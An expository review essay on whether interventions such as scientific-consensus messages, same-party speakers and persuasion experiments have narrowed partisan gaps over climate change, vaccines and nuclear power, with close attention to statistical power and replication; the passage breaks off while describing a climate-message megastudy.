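# Which Interventions Have Reduced Polarization over Scientific Risks

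## What counts as reducing polarization over a risk

Political groups disagree about how dangerous some things are, including climate change, nuclear power and vaccines. The best-studied case is climate change in the United States. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (Guber 2017) reports a 2015 Gallup poll in which 89% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected global warming to happen within their lifetime. Psychologists and political scientists have tried for years to narrow divisions like this one by telling people how many scientists agree, recruiting speakers from the audience's own party, bringing citizens together for moderated discussion, having people bet on the disputed facts and, more recently, having them talk with chatbots.

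It is hard to tell whether any of these methods worked, because surveys measure several different things as "risk", and a message can raise concern in every party without bringing the parties closer together.

### What the surveys ask

Factual belief concerns what is happening and why, such as whether the planet is warming and whether people cause it. Perceived risk concerns how bad the consequences will be, and policy support concerns what governments should do. A person can easily have one without the others. Someone can accept that fossil fuels warm the planet but expect the harm to be modest and oppose a carbon tax. Someone else can favor wind farms for the jobs and doubt the science.

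Bolsen and Druckman, in *Do Partisanship and Politicization Undermine the Impact of Scientific Consensus*, measured belief and policy support separately in a survey of 1,329 Americans in July 2014. Respondents who read that a report by 300 expert scientists traced climate change primarily to human activities were more likely than a control group to say that most scientists agree. The message did not directly increase their own belief in a human cause or their support for climate policy. Bolsen and Druckman argue that it had an indirect effect, since people who perceive agreement among scientists also tend to believe in a human cause, and those who believe this tend to favor action. They acknowledge that their design cannot test that chain directly. The study therefore supports the claim that the message changed perceptions of scientific agreement, but only weakly supports claims that it changed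 belief or policy support.

Many researchers ask a single question about risk and use it in place of other measures. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, had 1,540 Americans rate the risk that climate change poses to "human health, safety, or prosperity" from 0 to 10. They justify using one question on the grounds that such ratings correlate highly with more specific factual beliefs about a hazard. That is a fair reason to skip some questions about facts, but not to infer policy support from a risk rating. Respondents may also answer any of these questions to show loyalty to a side rather than to report a belief, which is called expressive responding.

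### The gap in numbers

The polarization gap is the difference between two groups' average answers to the same question. For example, if a survey asks people to rate their concern about climate change from 0 to 100, and Democrats average 80 while Republicans average 30, the gap is 50 points. Suppose three messages are each tested on equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

| Message | Democrats | Republicans | Change in overall average | Gap afterwards |
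|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: adds 3 to both | 83 | 33 | +3 | 50 |
| B: adds 1 and 6 | 81 | 36 | +3.5 | 45 |
| C: adds 4, subtracts 2 | 84 | 28 | +1 | 56 |

All three messages raise average concern, so a researcher who reported only the average could call each one a success. Message A produces a parallel shift, leaving the parties as far apart as they began. Message B narrows the gap. Message C widens it because it backfires among Republicans, moving them away from the position it argues for.

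The gap alone is not a sufficient measure either, because the direction each party moved also matters. A message that left Republicans at 30 and lowered Democrats to 75 would narrow the gap as much as message B does, but few people who worry about climate opinion would want it.

The scale itself can also produce some narrowing. If Democrats start at 80 on a 100-point scale and Republicans at 30, Democrats can rise by only 20 points and Republicans by 70. In Bolsen and Druckman's control group, 71% of the Democrats who scored high on a knowledge quiz already believed that most scientists agree, and the consensus statement had no detectable effect on that belief in their subgroup. Which party moved more can also depend on whether change is measured in points or relative to the starting level. In a 2019 draft of *Persuasion in Parallel*, the political scientist Alexander Coppock gives the example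 of support for same-sex marriage, which rose by 30 points among Democrats and 19 among Republicans between 2001 and 2017, so the gap in points grew. Relative to where each party started, support grew by 90% among Republicans and 70% among Democrats. Coppock concludes that it is not obvious which increase is bigger. The table shows gaps in points, which is the convention but not the only possible measure.

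### Why "no significant difference by party" is weak evidence

When the difference between a message's effects on the two parties is not statistically significant, researchers often report that the message worked about equally well for both. Very often, though, the sample was too small to reliably detect a difference.

The standard error of the difference between a message's effects on Democrats and Republicans is twice that of its overall effect. Suppose a researcher gives the message to half of N people, whose answers have standard deviation σ. The estimated effect is the difference between two averages of N/2 people each, so its standard error is √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N. To compare the parties, the researcher must split the same people into four groups of N/4 (treated and untreated Democrats, treated and untreated Republicans) and subtract one party's effect from the other's. This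 estimate combines the noise from four averages, each based on half as many people, so its standard error is 4σ/√N.

Suppose an experiment tests message B on 2,000 people, with a standard deviation of 30 points within each party. (For comparison, the climate ratings in the 2012 study, pooled across everyone, had a standard deviation of 3.4 on the ten-point scale.) The standard error is about 1.3 points for the average effect and 2.7 for the difference in effect between the parties. The experiment would detect message B's 3.5-point average increase roughly three times in four, but it would detect the 5-point narrowing of the gap less than half the time. So researchers testing a message that removes a tenth of the gap would, more often than not, report that it worked the same for both parties.

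Smaller differences are much harder to detect. Statisticians call a difference between effects an interaction, and Andrew Gelman (2018), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, analyzed an interaction half as large as the average effect. A study with an 80% chance of detecting its average effect needs that effect to lie 2.8 standard errors from zero. The interaction is half as large and its standard error is twice as large, so it lies only 0.7 of its own standard errors from zero. The study therefore has a 10% chance of finding a significant interaction, and the significant estimates overstate the true difference more than threefold on average.

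Because precision grows with the square root of the sample, detecting a party difference as large as the average effect takes four times as many people, and detecting one half as large takes sixteen times as many. If 500 people are enough to detect the average effect, the researcher needs 2,000 for the first and 8,000 for the second. Gelman's readers objected to the assumption that interactions are half the size of average effects, and Gelman (2023) treats it as a default for cases where an effect varies but is fairly stable. If a treatment adds 40 points in one group and nothing in the other, the interaction is twice the average effect and takes no extra people to detect. An ordinary experiment can therefore detect a message that works on only one party, but it will usually miss a modest narrowing of the gap between the parties.

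Researchers can also infer a party difference that their data don't support. A message may have a significant effect among Democrats (3 points, standard error 1.4) and a non-significant one among Republicans (2 points, same standard error). The difference between the parties is then only 1 point with a standard error of 2, which is not good evidence that Republicans resisted the message. The statistics blog Data Colada lists this inference among the reasons why so many underpowered studies seem to find interactions. Bolsen and Druckman had small subgroups, with 264 high-knowledge Republicans spread over five conditions, about 53 in each, and 173 low-knowledge Republicans, about 35 in each. Their conclusion that party identity limits the effect of the consensus message among knowledgeable Republicans may be right, but groups that small provide only weak evidence for it. The most useful result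 in any such study is the confidence interval around the party difference, especially whether it excludes a change in the gap large enough to matter.

### Party leaders and the climate divide

Which method is likely to close a gap depends on its cause. One explanation is party cues, which are signals of where a party or its leaders stand. Few people can check climate science themselves, so they look to politicians they trust, and sometimes they move away from the positions of politicians they dislike.

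The American history fits this explanation well. Guber recalls that the Senate passed the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 with no votes against. When Congress strengthened the law in 1990, the House voted 401 to 25 in favor, and Jim Inhofe, a Republican from Tulsa, cosponsored the bill. After negotiations began on the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set mandatory limits on greenhouse gas emissions, conservatives attacked its cost and the science behind it. By 2013, more than 70 points separated the average Democrat in Congress from the average Republican on the voting scorecard of the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group. In February 2015 Inhofe, by then chairman of the Senate's environment committee, threw a snowball on the Senate floor to mock the idea of global warming.

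The public divided over climate change later than its leaders did. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula review the polls in *Unbalanced*, an essay for the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank. Before the Kyoto Protocol, Democrats and Republicans differed little in their beliefs about climate change. The gap between the parties in the share who worry about it a great deal grew from 14 points in 2000 to 49 points in 2017.

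Researchers disagree about which leaders polarized the public over climate change. A common account blames industry-funded campaigns to manufacture doubt. Merkley and Stecula reply that these voices got little news coverage and that Republican politicians were ambiguous for a long time. Under George W. Bush, fewer than 20% of Republican politicians' messages in the news cast doubt on climate science. Democratic politicians took a clear position and at times appeared in more than half of all climate stories. The most prominent of them was Al Gore, whom 75% of Republicans viewed unfavorably when his documentary came out in 2006. In *Party Cues in the News* (2020), Merkley and Stecula compared nearly 200 polls with an automated count of party messages and found that Republican skepticism was associated with Democratic messages in particular. They also ran an experiment on 3,000 people, in which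 Republicans who saw Democratic politicians endorse climate science reported more doubt about it.

The polling evidence is correlational, and much else changed in American politics over the same years, including the rise of the Tea Party and a sharp turn in Republican rhetoric under Obama. The experiment is better evidence that Democratic messengers can repel Republicans, though its participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online labor market, and do not represent the country. I think it is safer to conclude that leaders of some kind drove the split than that Democrats were the main cause. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compares climate change with evolution, which is equally settled among scientists. Conservatives who follow the news more closely are more skeptical about climate change, but their views on evolution are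 unrelated to how closely they follow the news. If cues from leaders created the gap, changing the speaker might shrink it, so experimenters have tested Republican speakers on Republican audiences.

### Reasoning to protect an identity

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, attributes polarization over risk to cultural cognition, the tendency of people to form perceptions of risk that fit the values of the groups they belong to. His theory sorts people by two scales. Hierarchical individualists respect rank and dislike collective interference, while egalitarian communitarians want equality and collective provision. Hierarchical individualists have reason to resist environmental warnings, which invite restrictions on industry. In the 2012 study, they rated climate risk at 3.15 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.4 for egalitarian communitarians.

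Kahan and colleagues' study became famous for finding that the gap between the two groups was widest among the members who knew the most science and were best with numbers. If ignorance caused the disagreement, the gap should have been narrowest among them. Among egalitarian communitarians, concern rose slightly with science literacy and numeracy (a correlation of 0.08), and among hierarchical individualists it fell slightly (−0.12). The gap over nuclear power followed the same pattern.

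Kahan and colleagues explain this through incentives. One person's opinion about the climate has no effect on the climate, but it can greatly affect that person's standing among friends and colleagues. They imagine an Oklahoma oil refinery worker who worries about warming and a Boston English professor who calls the scientific consensus a hoax. Both would suffer socially. Each therefore has an incentive to believe what their peers believe, and people who reason well are better at finding reasons to do so.

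The correlations are small, and a survey cannot show that people use their skill in this way. A later experiment by Kahan's group seemed to show that they do. Participants read a table of results from an invented study and had to work out what it showed. In one version, given in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75. It rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. Crime therefore rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and 84% of those without, but a hasty reader might compare 223 with 107 and blame gun control. Kahan's group randomized which answer was correct. Numerate participants did better than others only when the correct answer suited their politics. This effect became known as "motivated numeracy."

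The finding that highly numerate people are more polarized has not held up well. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (*No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, 2023) count one successful independent replication, in Australia, against six failures and three mixed results. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (*Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, 2019) tested 746 Western Europeans on immigration and reported reproducing the numeracy effect, but found no greater polarization among the highly numerate. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (*COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, 2022) gave 1,114 people tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns, and Democrats and Republicans read them about equally well.

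*Key Insight* (2017), a post on the site of Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project, questioned whether one of the earliest failed replications was convincing. Kahan and Peters also argued that small convenience samples could not settle the matter. To meet that objection, Stagnaro and colleagues used a nationally representative probability sample of 2,355 Americans, twice the size of the original, and covered five contentious issues. One of the original researchers had agreed beforehand that the panel was good enough. More numerate people read the tables more accurately whether or not the answer suited them, and the interaction was almost exactly zero. On gun control, the original topic, less numerate participants were more biased, but with under 500 people per topic, that result deserves little trust.

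People in the new sample were still 9.3 percentage points more likely to get the answer right when it agreed with their politics, so identity does affect how people read evidence. The 2012 correlation also still holds, but skilled self-deception is now a weak explanation for it. Another possibility is that people who know more science also follow politics more closely and know better what their side thinks, which would fit Tesler's results.

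### Distrust and different starting points

Groups can also diverge without any motive to do so, because they may trust scientists unequally or come to new evidence with different prior information. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how large the effect of each difference can be. Coppock's draft gives the example of a climate skeptic who thinks there is a 1% chance that climate change is real and then reads a scientific report that the earth is warming. The skeptic thinks scientists would write such a report almost regardless, with probability 0.99 if climate change is real and 0.98 if it is not. The revised belief is (0.99 × 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.99), or 1.01%, so the report has barely changed the skeptic's mind.

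A reader who starts at the same 1% but thinks scientists would publish a false alarm just 5% of the time ends at about 17% after the same report. An equally trusting reader who starts at 50% ends at 95%. These two readers handled the evidence identically and remain far apart, though more reports of the same quality would bring them together. The distrustful reader would need a different messenger, or a reason to think better of scientists.

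None of this proves that people reason by Bayes' rule. Coppock points out that the rule is consistent with any response, even backfire, if a person thinks a report of warming is more likely when the earth is not warming. Experiments on messages alone therefore cannot separate honest distrust from identity protection. But the two explanations imply different remedies, which can be tested.

### Persuasion in parallel

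Coppock (2022) reports a series of randomized experiments in *Persuasion in Parallel* in which messages almost never backfire, although they often would if people defended their identities as fiercely as the cultural cognition account implies. Partisans on both sides move in the direction of the information by roughly similar amounts. In the 2019 draft of the book, the typical effect is about 5 percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation, and a third to a half of it remains after ten days.

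In one experiment, Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby had people read a newspaper article in which the Republican senator Rand Paul argued for a flat tax. Before any persuasion, Democrats and Republicans were more than one point apart on a seven-point scale in an online sample, and about 2.5 points apart in a sample of policy professionals. Both parties in both samples moved toward the flat tax by between half a point and a full point.

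The online sample of about 1,000 people was also too small to distinguish a parallel shift from a half-point change in the gap, if the answers had a standard deviation near 2. Coppock's case rests on the same pattern appearing in many experiments. That is strong evidence against frequent backfire, but weaker evidence for exactly equal effects in both parties, which Coppock does not claim. Some differences between the parties are statistically significant, such as an effect of 3 points in one and 5 in the other. Coppock judges that such differences rarely matter politically, and two points is little compared with a gap of 50.

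Coppock's claim is about persuasive information, meaning arguments and evidence. It mostly sets aside group cues, which Coppock accepts can push people the other way, so the Republicans who grew more doubtful after a cue from Democratic politicians don't contradict it. This limit matters for climate because a real message usually combines an argument with a cue from whoever is speaking.

A message that persuades both parties equally can still change the gap between them if one party is more likely to see it. If it moves everyone who sees it by the same 3 points, the gap narrows when a larger share of Republicans than Democrats sees it and widens when the reverse is true. Experimenters deliberately remove this difference in exposure by showing the message to a random half of each party. A parallel shift in their data therefore can't show whether the message would narrow or widen the gap outside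 the experiment, where Democrats and Republicans follow different news.

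## Telling people how many scientists agree

One of the most heavily tested messages about any contested risk is "97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening." It tells people how many scientists agree, without giving evidence about the climate or proposing a policy. Most people get the level of agreement wrong. In 2014, only 12% of Americans put it at 90% or more.

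The political strategist Frank Luntz argued in 2002 that the public would change its views on global warming if it came to think scientists had settled the question, so he advised keeping scientific uncertainty at the center of the debate. Consensus messages apply the same reasoning for the opposite purpose, telling people how many scientists agree in order to change their views.

### The gateway belief model

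The theory behind consensus messages is the gateway belief model. In this model, reading the 97% figure raises perceived consensus, a person's estimate of the share of scientists who agree. A higher estimate strengthens the beliefs that climate change is happening and that people cause it, and it increases worry. The two beliefs also add to worry, and all three raise support for public action. Perceived consensus is called the "gateway" because the message affects everything else through it. The effect should shrink at each step, since the message is about agreement among scientists and relates only indirectly to support for policy.

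van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, tested the chain on 1,104 Americans. Ten groups saw the figure in different forms, such as plain text, a pie chart or a metaphor, and an eleventh read unrelated news stories. Everyone answered the same questions on scales from 0 to 100 before and after. Estimates of scientific agreement rose 12.8 points more among people who saw a message than in the control group.

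The published estimates for each link imply that the 12.8-point rise in perceived consensus should increase support for action by only about half a point on a 100-point scale, even if every link in the model is causal. Each extra point of perceived consensus went with 0.12 points of belief that climate change is happening, 0.15 points of belief in a human cause and 0.07 points of worry. The two beliefs should therefore rise by 1.5 and 1.9 points. Worry should rise by 0.9 points directly and by another 0.4 through the beliefs, or 1.3 in all. Each point of either belief went with 0.08 points of support for action, and each point of worry with 0.19. Support should therefore rise by 1.5 × 0.08 + 1.9 × 0.08 + 1.3 × 0.19, or about 0.5 points.

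### Kahan's objection

Dan Kahan, whose theory of cultural cognition gave little reason to expect such a message to work, reanalyzed the data in *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* (2017). The published averages for belief, worry and support had combined people who saw a message with those who did not, so Kahan separated the two groups. Among people who saw a message, support for action rose 2.1 points more and belief that climate change is happening rose 2.5 points more, but neither difference was statistically significant. The control group, whose reading included an item about a Star Wars cartoon series, also became slightly more certain that the climate was changing. Worry and belief in a human cause did rise significantly more with the message, but the message accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how those answers changed.

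The question about human causes asked respondents to assume that climate change is happening, so it could not show whether anyone who denied warming had changed their mind. In an earlier post for the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan compared this to asking people how many angels fit on the head of a pin, assuming there are angels.

Kahan's more basic complaint is that researchers randomized the message but not perceived consensus itself. Random assignment therefore shows that the message raised perceived consensus, but not that perceived consensus then raised anything else. The estimates of those later effects are correlations between changes in people's answers, and a respondent who wanted to please the researchers could have raised several answers at once.

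van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2017), in *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?*, replied that a message can have an indirect effect even when its total effect is too small to detect. They also pointed out that their model used changes in each person's answers, and that the message had no remaining effect on beliefs once they took perceived consensus into account. This answers only part of the complaint. Measuring changes removes stable differences between people, but it can't rule out a common cause of several changes in the same person.

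Their reply about sample size is stronger. The experiment had 989 people in the message groups and only 115 in the control group, which made it about as precise as an evenly split experiment with 412 people. It could easily have missed a real effect of two points.

### A replication six times as large

van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2019), in *The Gateway Belief Model*, repeated the experiment on 6,301 Americans and put half of them in the control group. To hide the purpose, they mixed the climate questions with questions about drunk driving and the Apple Watch, and told people that the statement came at random from a large database. Perceived consensus rose 16.8 points among people who saw the message and 0.6 points in the control group.

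This time the message significantly raised all the other measures too. On seven-point scales, belief that global warming is happening rose by 0.13 points, belief in a human cause by 0.20, worry by 0.10 and support for action by 0.08. An increase of 0.08 is equivalent to eight people in a hundred moving up one point while the rest stay the same.

Kahan had objected to the plan to enlarge the sample sixfold because a big enough sample makes even a trivial effect statistically significant. He was right about significance, but the dispute was about the size of the effects, which a bigger sample measures better. Kahan had suspected that beliefs might not move at all. The replication shows that they do, though he was right that they barely move.

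The published effect sizes make the changes in people's answers look larger than they are. An effect size, written d or g, is the difference between the treated and control groups in standard deviations. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. The 2019 figures use the standard deviation of the *changes* in people's answers. These changes vary much less from person to person than the answers do, so this makes the effects look larger than they would in studies that question people only once. Using the standard deviation of the answers instead cuts the effects on beliefs, worry and support roughly in half.

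### Pooled results and a test in 27 countries

One preregistered meta-analysis combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. A single exposure to a consensus message raised perceived consensus by g = 0.55 and belief in the scientific facts by g = 0.12.

Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022), in *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, pooled 20 American experiments on climate with 19,200 participants. The average effect on the outcomes the messages were meant to change, including belief, perceived risk, worry and policy support but not perceived consensus, was g = 0.09 (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.13). The experiments came from a broader meta-analysis of 76 experiments, in which consensus messages did about as well as other kinds of climate message.

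Nearly all of this evidence came from the United States and a few other rich countries. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) recruited 10,527 people online on six continents for *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*. About a third read the usual 97% sentence. The control group read that 97% of dentists recommend brushing your teeth twice a day, so that everyone had just seen the same number. The table compares the results with the American replication.

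| Outcome | United States, as published | United States, in standard deviations of the answers | 27 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Climate change is happening | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| People cause it | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Worry | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

On a common scale, the two experiments produced very similar results for beliefs and worry. In the 27 countries, the data gave weak evidence *against* any direct effect on support for action. The participants there were not representative of their countries, and 68% had a university degree. They initially underestimated the consensus by 12 points on average, compared with about 30 in the American sample. They therefore had less to correct, which probably explains much of the smaller effect on perceived consensus.

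A third group in the same test read a longer message, which added that 88% of climate scientists agree that climate change is a crisis. The longer message had no more effect than the short one on worry, support for action or even the belief that climate change is a crisis. People's guesses about that figure were already only 4 points too low, so most had little to learn from it.

Some of the rise in perceived consensus may come from people remembering the number they were shown. In the 2015 experiment, nearly a third of the people who saw a message answered exactly 97 afterwards. *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* reanalyzes the American replication and the 27-country data and argues that people do correct a mistaken belief about the consensus. The dentist statement supports this, since the control group would also have had 97 in mind. But people can learn that scientists agree without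 changing their own views on climate. Rode, Iqbal and colleagues (2021) gave 1,048 people either a plain consensus statement, a news article containing one, the same article without it, or a control condition. The plain statement and the article containing one raised perceived agreement about equally, and neither changed any other climate attitude.

### When researchers ask for opinions first

In most of these experiments, researchers ask people what they think, show them the message, and ask again. Chinn and Hart (2021), in *Effects of consensus messages and political ideology on climate change attitudes*, tested whether the opening questions affect the results. They showed consensus messages to climate skeptics and asked only some of them for their views beforehand. The messages raised estimates of scientific agreement, but they changed climate beliefs and attitudes only among people who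 had been asked beforehand. Chinn and Hart concluded that the effects on beliefs were probably an artifact of the design.

van der Linden, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Consensus Messages and the Importance of a Pre-Test*, answered that opening questions make an experiment more precise. This is certainly true. In the 2019 replication the answers on support for action had a standard deviation of 1.55 points, while the changes in those answers had one of about 0.9. Asking first was therefore worth roughly as much as tripling the sample. An effect of the same size could be significant with the opening questions and invisible without them, even if the questions did nothing to *cause* it.

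Asking people to estimate the scientific consensus before telling them the figure may affect their later answers. A person who guesses 60% and then reads 97% will almost certainly notice the difference, and may feel some pressure to show that it mattered when asked the climate questions again. *Influences of study design on the effectiveness of consensus messaging*, a study of messages about medicinal cannabis, found evidence of this kind of sensitization. Its participants also often moved in the opposite direction from the one the researchers expected.

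In the 27-country test, Većkalov and colleagues asked about beliefs, worry and support only after the message. With 7,000 people in the two groups, they still found effects on belief of 0.06 to 0.10. The effect on beliefs is therefore probably real but very small, which is consistent with Chinn and Hart finding nothing significant when they left out the opening questions. However, Većkalov and colleagues did ask people to guess the consensus first, because earlier work suggested that guessing makes the message more effective. Advertisements don't ask readers to guess, so a campaign may well achieve less than these experiments did.

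### Whether the message narrows the gap

van der Linden and his coauthors have argued since 2015 that the message works especially well on the right, and for perceived consensus the data agree with them. In the American replication liberals began by estimating agreement at 76% and conservatives at 62%. Conservatives then moved further, as did Republicans and people who doubted global warming. This is a gap-closing effect, because it brought the two sides' averages closer together.

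The gap between liberals' and conservatives' estimates would narrow even if conservatives were no more open to the message than liberals. If everyone who read the figure moved halfway from their own estimate to 97%, liberals would go from 76% to 86.5% and conservatives from 62% to 79.5%, so the gap would fall from 14 points to 7. Većkalov and colleagues found this kind of pattern. People on the right corrected their estimates slightly more overall, but among people who began with the same estimate, those on the left moved more.

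The message narrows the political gap in perceived consensus, but not in what people believe about the climate. In the American replication, its effects on belief, worry and support for action did not reliably differ by ideology or party. Kahan had found the same in the 2015 data, where Republicans moved more than Democrats only on perceived consensus.

van der Linden and colleagues do report a small indirect narrowing in 2019. Conservatives' perceived consensus rose more, and perceived consensus predicts support for action, so they calculate that the message indirectly raised support more among conservatives. The indirect effect was 0.005 in standardized units. The same model estimates a direct effect of −0.01, which runs the other way and is not distinguishable from zero. Adding the two gives no evidence that support for action converged at all.

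Rode and colleagues' pooled experiments give the best estimate for attitudes. The effect was 0.11 standard deviations among liberals, 0.08 among moderates and 0.06 among conservatives. The difference between liberals and conservatives was 0.05, with a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.12, so the message might have narrowed the gap by as much as 0.03 or widened it by as much as 0.12. The cultural groups in Kahan's 2012 study differed by about 1.25 standard deviations on climate risk. Even a reduction of 0.03 would remove only about 2% of a gap that size.

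Većkalov and colleagues' description of the message as "non-polarizing" is fair but modest. The message shifts the beliefs and attitudes of opposing groups by nearly the same, very small amount.

Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that an estimate of what other people think does not threaten anyone's identity, which would explain why conservatives change their estimates of scientific agreement so easily. It may also explain why their own views then change so little, since a person can agree that 97% of climate scientists say something and still think those scientists are wrong or dishonest. The skeptic in the earlier example, who expects scientists to report warming whether or not it is happening, learns almost nothing from hearing that nearly all of them do.

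The message also improves other people's opinion of scientists. *Learning from and about scientists* (2024), an experiment on a nationally representative sample of 2,545 Americans, found that reading about the consensus raised people's opinion of climate scientists, especially of their skill. Perceived credibility accounted for up to about 40% of the message's effect on belief in climate change. Two further messages, designed to change how people see climate scientists, raised belief more than the consensus figure did alone.

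### Reactance and backfire

Critics have worried that the message might do harm among conservatives by provoking reactance, the anger and counterarguing with which people sometimes respond when they notice that someone is trying to persuade them. Rode and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ma and colleagues (2019) found that climate skeptics, particularly Republicans and independents, reported more reactance after reading a consensus message. Ma and colleagues' analysis also suggested that the reactance lowered support for climate policy. Van der Linden and colleagues replied the same year that the message does not cause reactance, although conservatives in their data rated it as more manipulative than liberals did.

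The two teams had used different procedures, so Chinn and Hart (2021) ran an experiment using both teams' procedures and measures. They found that consensus messages do cause reactance, mainly among Republicans and people who don't believe humans are changing the climate. van der Linden, Cook and colleagues (2021), in *Do Climate Change Consensus Messages Cause Reactance?*, responded that the difference between the parties was too small to be strong evidence.

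Reactance matters to this debate only if it changes people's views on climate, and the experiments on reactance did not report the message's total effect on those views. Ma and colleagues inferred the harm to policy support from an indirect path. Kahan criticized this kind of inference in the gateway model, and it deserves the same caution here. The pooled estimate for conservatives is positive, at 0.06, with a confidence interval from just below zero to 0.13. Some conservatives may well resent the message, but on average it does not backfire.

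The one prominent report of backfire is Cook and Lewandowsky (2016), which found that consensus information made Americans with strong free-market views less accepting of climate science. A year later, Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker did not find this in a larger American sample, where the information partly offset the influence of free-market ideology. Kahan also counts Bolsen and Druckman's result among knowledgeable Republicans as a backfire, but that result comes from groups of about 50 people. Rode and colleagues' model predicts effects on conservatives from −0.06 to 0.19, so individual experiments will still sometimes find a small negative effect.

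### How long it lasts, and what happens outside a survey

Deryugina and Shurchkov (2016) is one of the very few studies that followed up with participants months later. Immediately after reading a consensus message, Americans gave a higher probability that human activity is changing the climate, but they did not support climate policies any more than before. Six months later, their estimates no longer differed significantly from where they had started. Većkalov and colleagues cite several studies in which the change in *perceived consensus* was still detectable days or weeks later. That is encouraging, but perceived consensus is the least important outcome, and it is also the one that changes most.

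In public, opponents can also answer a message. In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2017) showed people the consensus message together with a real petition claiming that there is no consensus. The petition canceled most of the message's effect, but warning people that it was misleading preserved up to two-thirds of that effect. This is good evidence that forewarning helps, and that ordinary experiments, where nobody argues back, overestimate the effects of messages.

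A conversation may change beliefs more than a sentence on a screen. In *Consensus Messaging Shifts Beliefs About Climate Change in a Field Experiment* (2026), research assistants read a script on climate change to 158 people at their front doors. The shift in beliefs is useful evidence from outside the laboratory, but the sample is tiny. If half of those people heard the consensus message and the researchers simply compared the two halves, the experiment would have had about a 12% chance of detecting the belief effect of 0.12 from the pooled studies. When a study that small does detect an effect, its estimate is usually too large. People may also have overstated their agreement, since it is harder to disagree with a polite stranger at the door than with a web page.

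### Vaccines, modified food and nuclear power

The 43-experiment meta-analysis found that consensus messages had very similar effects for climate change and genetically modified food, so it gives little sign that they work better on hazards that political parties argue about less. *When experts matter*, a set of experiments on 5,087 people in Spain, found that consensus messages strengthened the belief that genetically modified organisms are safe, but no version of the message changed beliefs about vaccines. Misconceptions about modified organisms were especially common in the sample, so there was more for the message to correct.

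*Strong correlational but no causal evidence* tests the gateway model for vaccination, in which telling people that scientists agree raises perceived agreement, which in turn raises support for vaccination. A consensus message raised perceived agreement by about 10 percentage points, whether or not participants had first been asked for an estimate. People who perceived more agreement also supported vaccination more, but the experiments gave no causal evidence that perceiving more agreement increases support. We would expect this pattern if trust in scientists makes people both perceive agreement and support vaccines.

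Nuclear power is an especially useful case because the parties are reversed, with 60% of Republicans and 39% of Democrats in favor in a 2022 Gallup poll. Telling people that scientists favor expansion would narrow the gap if it won over Democrats. In an experiment published in 2026 on about 1,630 Americans from Mechanical Turk, some participants read that 65% of scientists support expanding nuclear energy, and others read what percentage of one party supports it. Those who read about scientists raised their estimates of agreement among scientists by about 9 points relative to the others, and conservatives raised theirs less than liberals did.

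The effects on attitudes are hard to interpret. People who raised their estimates more also viewed nuclear power more favorably, yet when the researchers analyzed the causal chain, they found that the scientists' message, by raising estimates, made views *less* favorable. Every participant saw some figure, so there was no untreated group to settle the matter. A figure of 65% is also a weak consensus, since it implies that about a third of scientists do not agree. Anyone writing such a message about advanced AI would face the same difficulty, because expert opinion on it varies widely.

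The most impressive result for a consensus message comes from a Czech trial that measured COVID-19 vaccination rather than opinions on a scale. For *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (2022), Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues surveyed 9,650 Czech doctors and found that 90% trusted the vaccines. They then asked a nationally representative sample of 2,101 people to guess that figure, and the most common answer was 50%. They told a random half of the sample the true figure. Vaccination was about four percentage points higher in that half over the following nine months, and the difference did not fade.

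The message had several advantages in this case. The typical guess was 40 points too low, much further off than the average guess about climate scientists. Many people know a doctor personally and already take medical advice from one. People who learned the figure could also act on it. As Kahan points out, being wrong about the climate does an individual almost no harm, but someone who is wrong about a vaccine may fall seriously ill, and so has good reason to pay attention to what doctors think.

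## Ten climate messages tested against each other

Researchers usually test one climate message at a time, and each team uses its own participants, questions and control group. Their results can't show whether, say, a consensus statement persuades people more than an appeal to patriotism. In a megastudy, researchers can make that comparison because they randomly assign participants among many messages and measure every message against the same control group on the same questions.

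*A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) compared the ten most-cited ways of talking to Americans about climate change. Because the study was a registered report, *Nature Climate Change* reviewed and accepted the plan before the researchers collected the data, and agreed to publish the main results whether or not the messages worked.

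### Choosing the messages

According to an online summary of the paper, the team gathered 157 candidate papers from earlier reviews, experts' suggestions and its own searches, ranked them by three measures of citation, and took the top ten strategies. Robb Willer, a Stanford sociologist who helped lead the project, described it in an interview for Reinhart and Pobis (2026), *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides*, as essentially an audit of the published literature. Ranking by citations makes sense for an audit, but it favors findings that looked striking when they first appeared, and striking findings from small samples are often partly luck.

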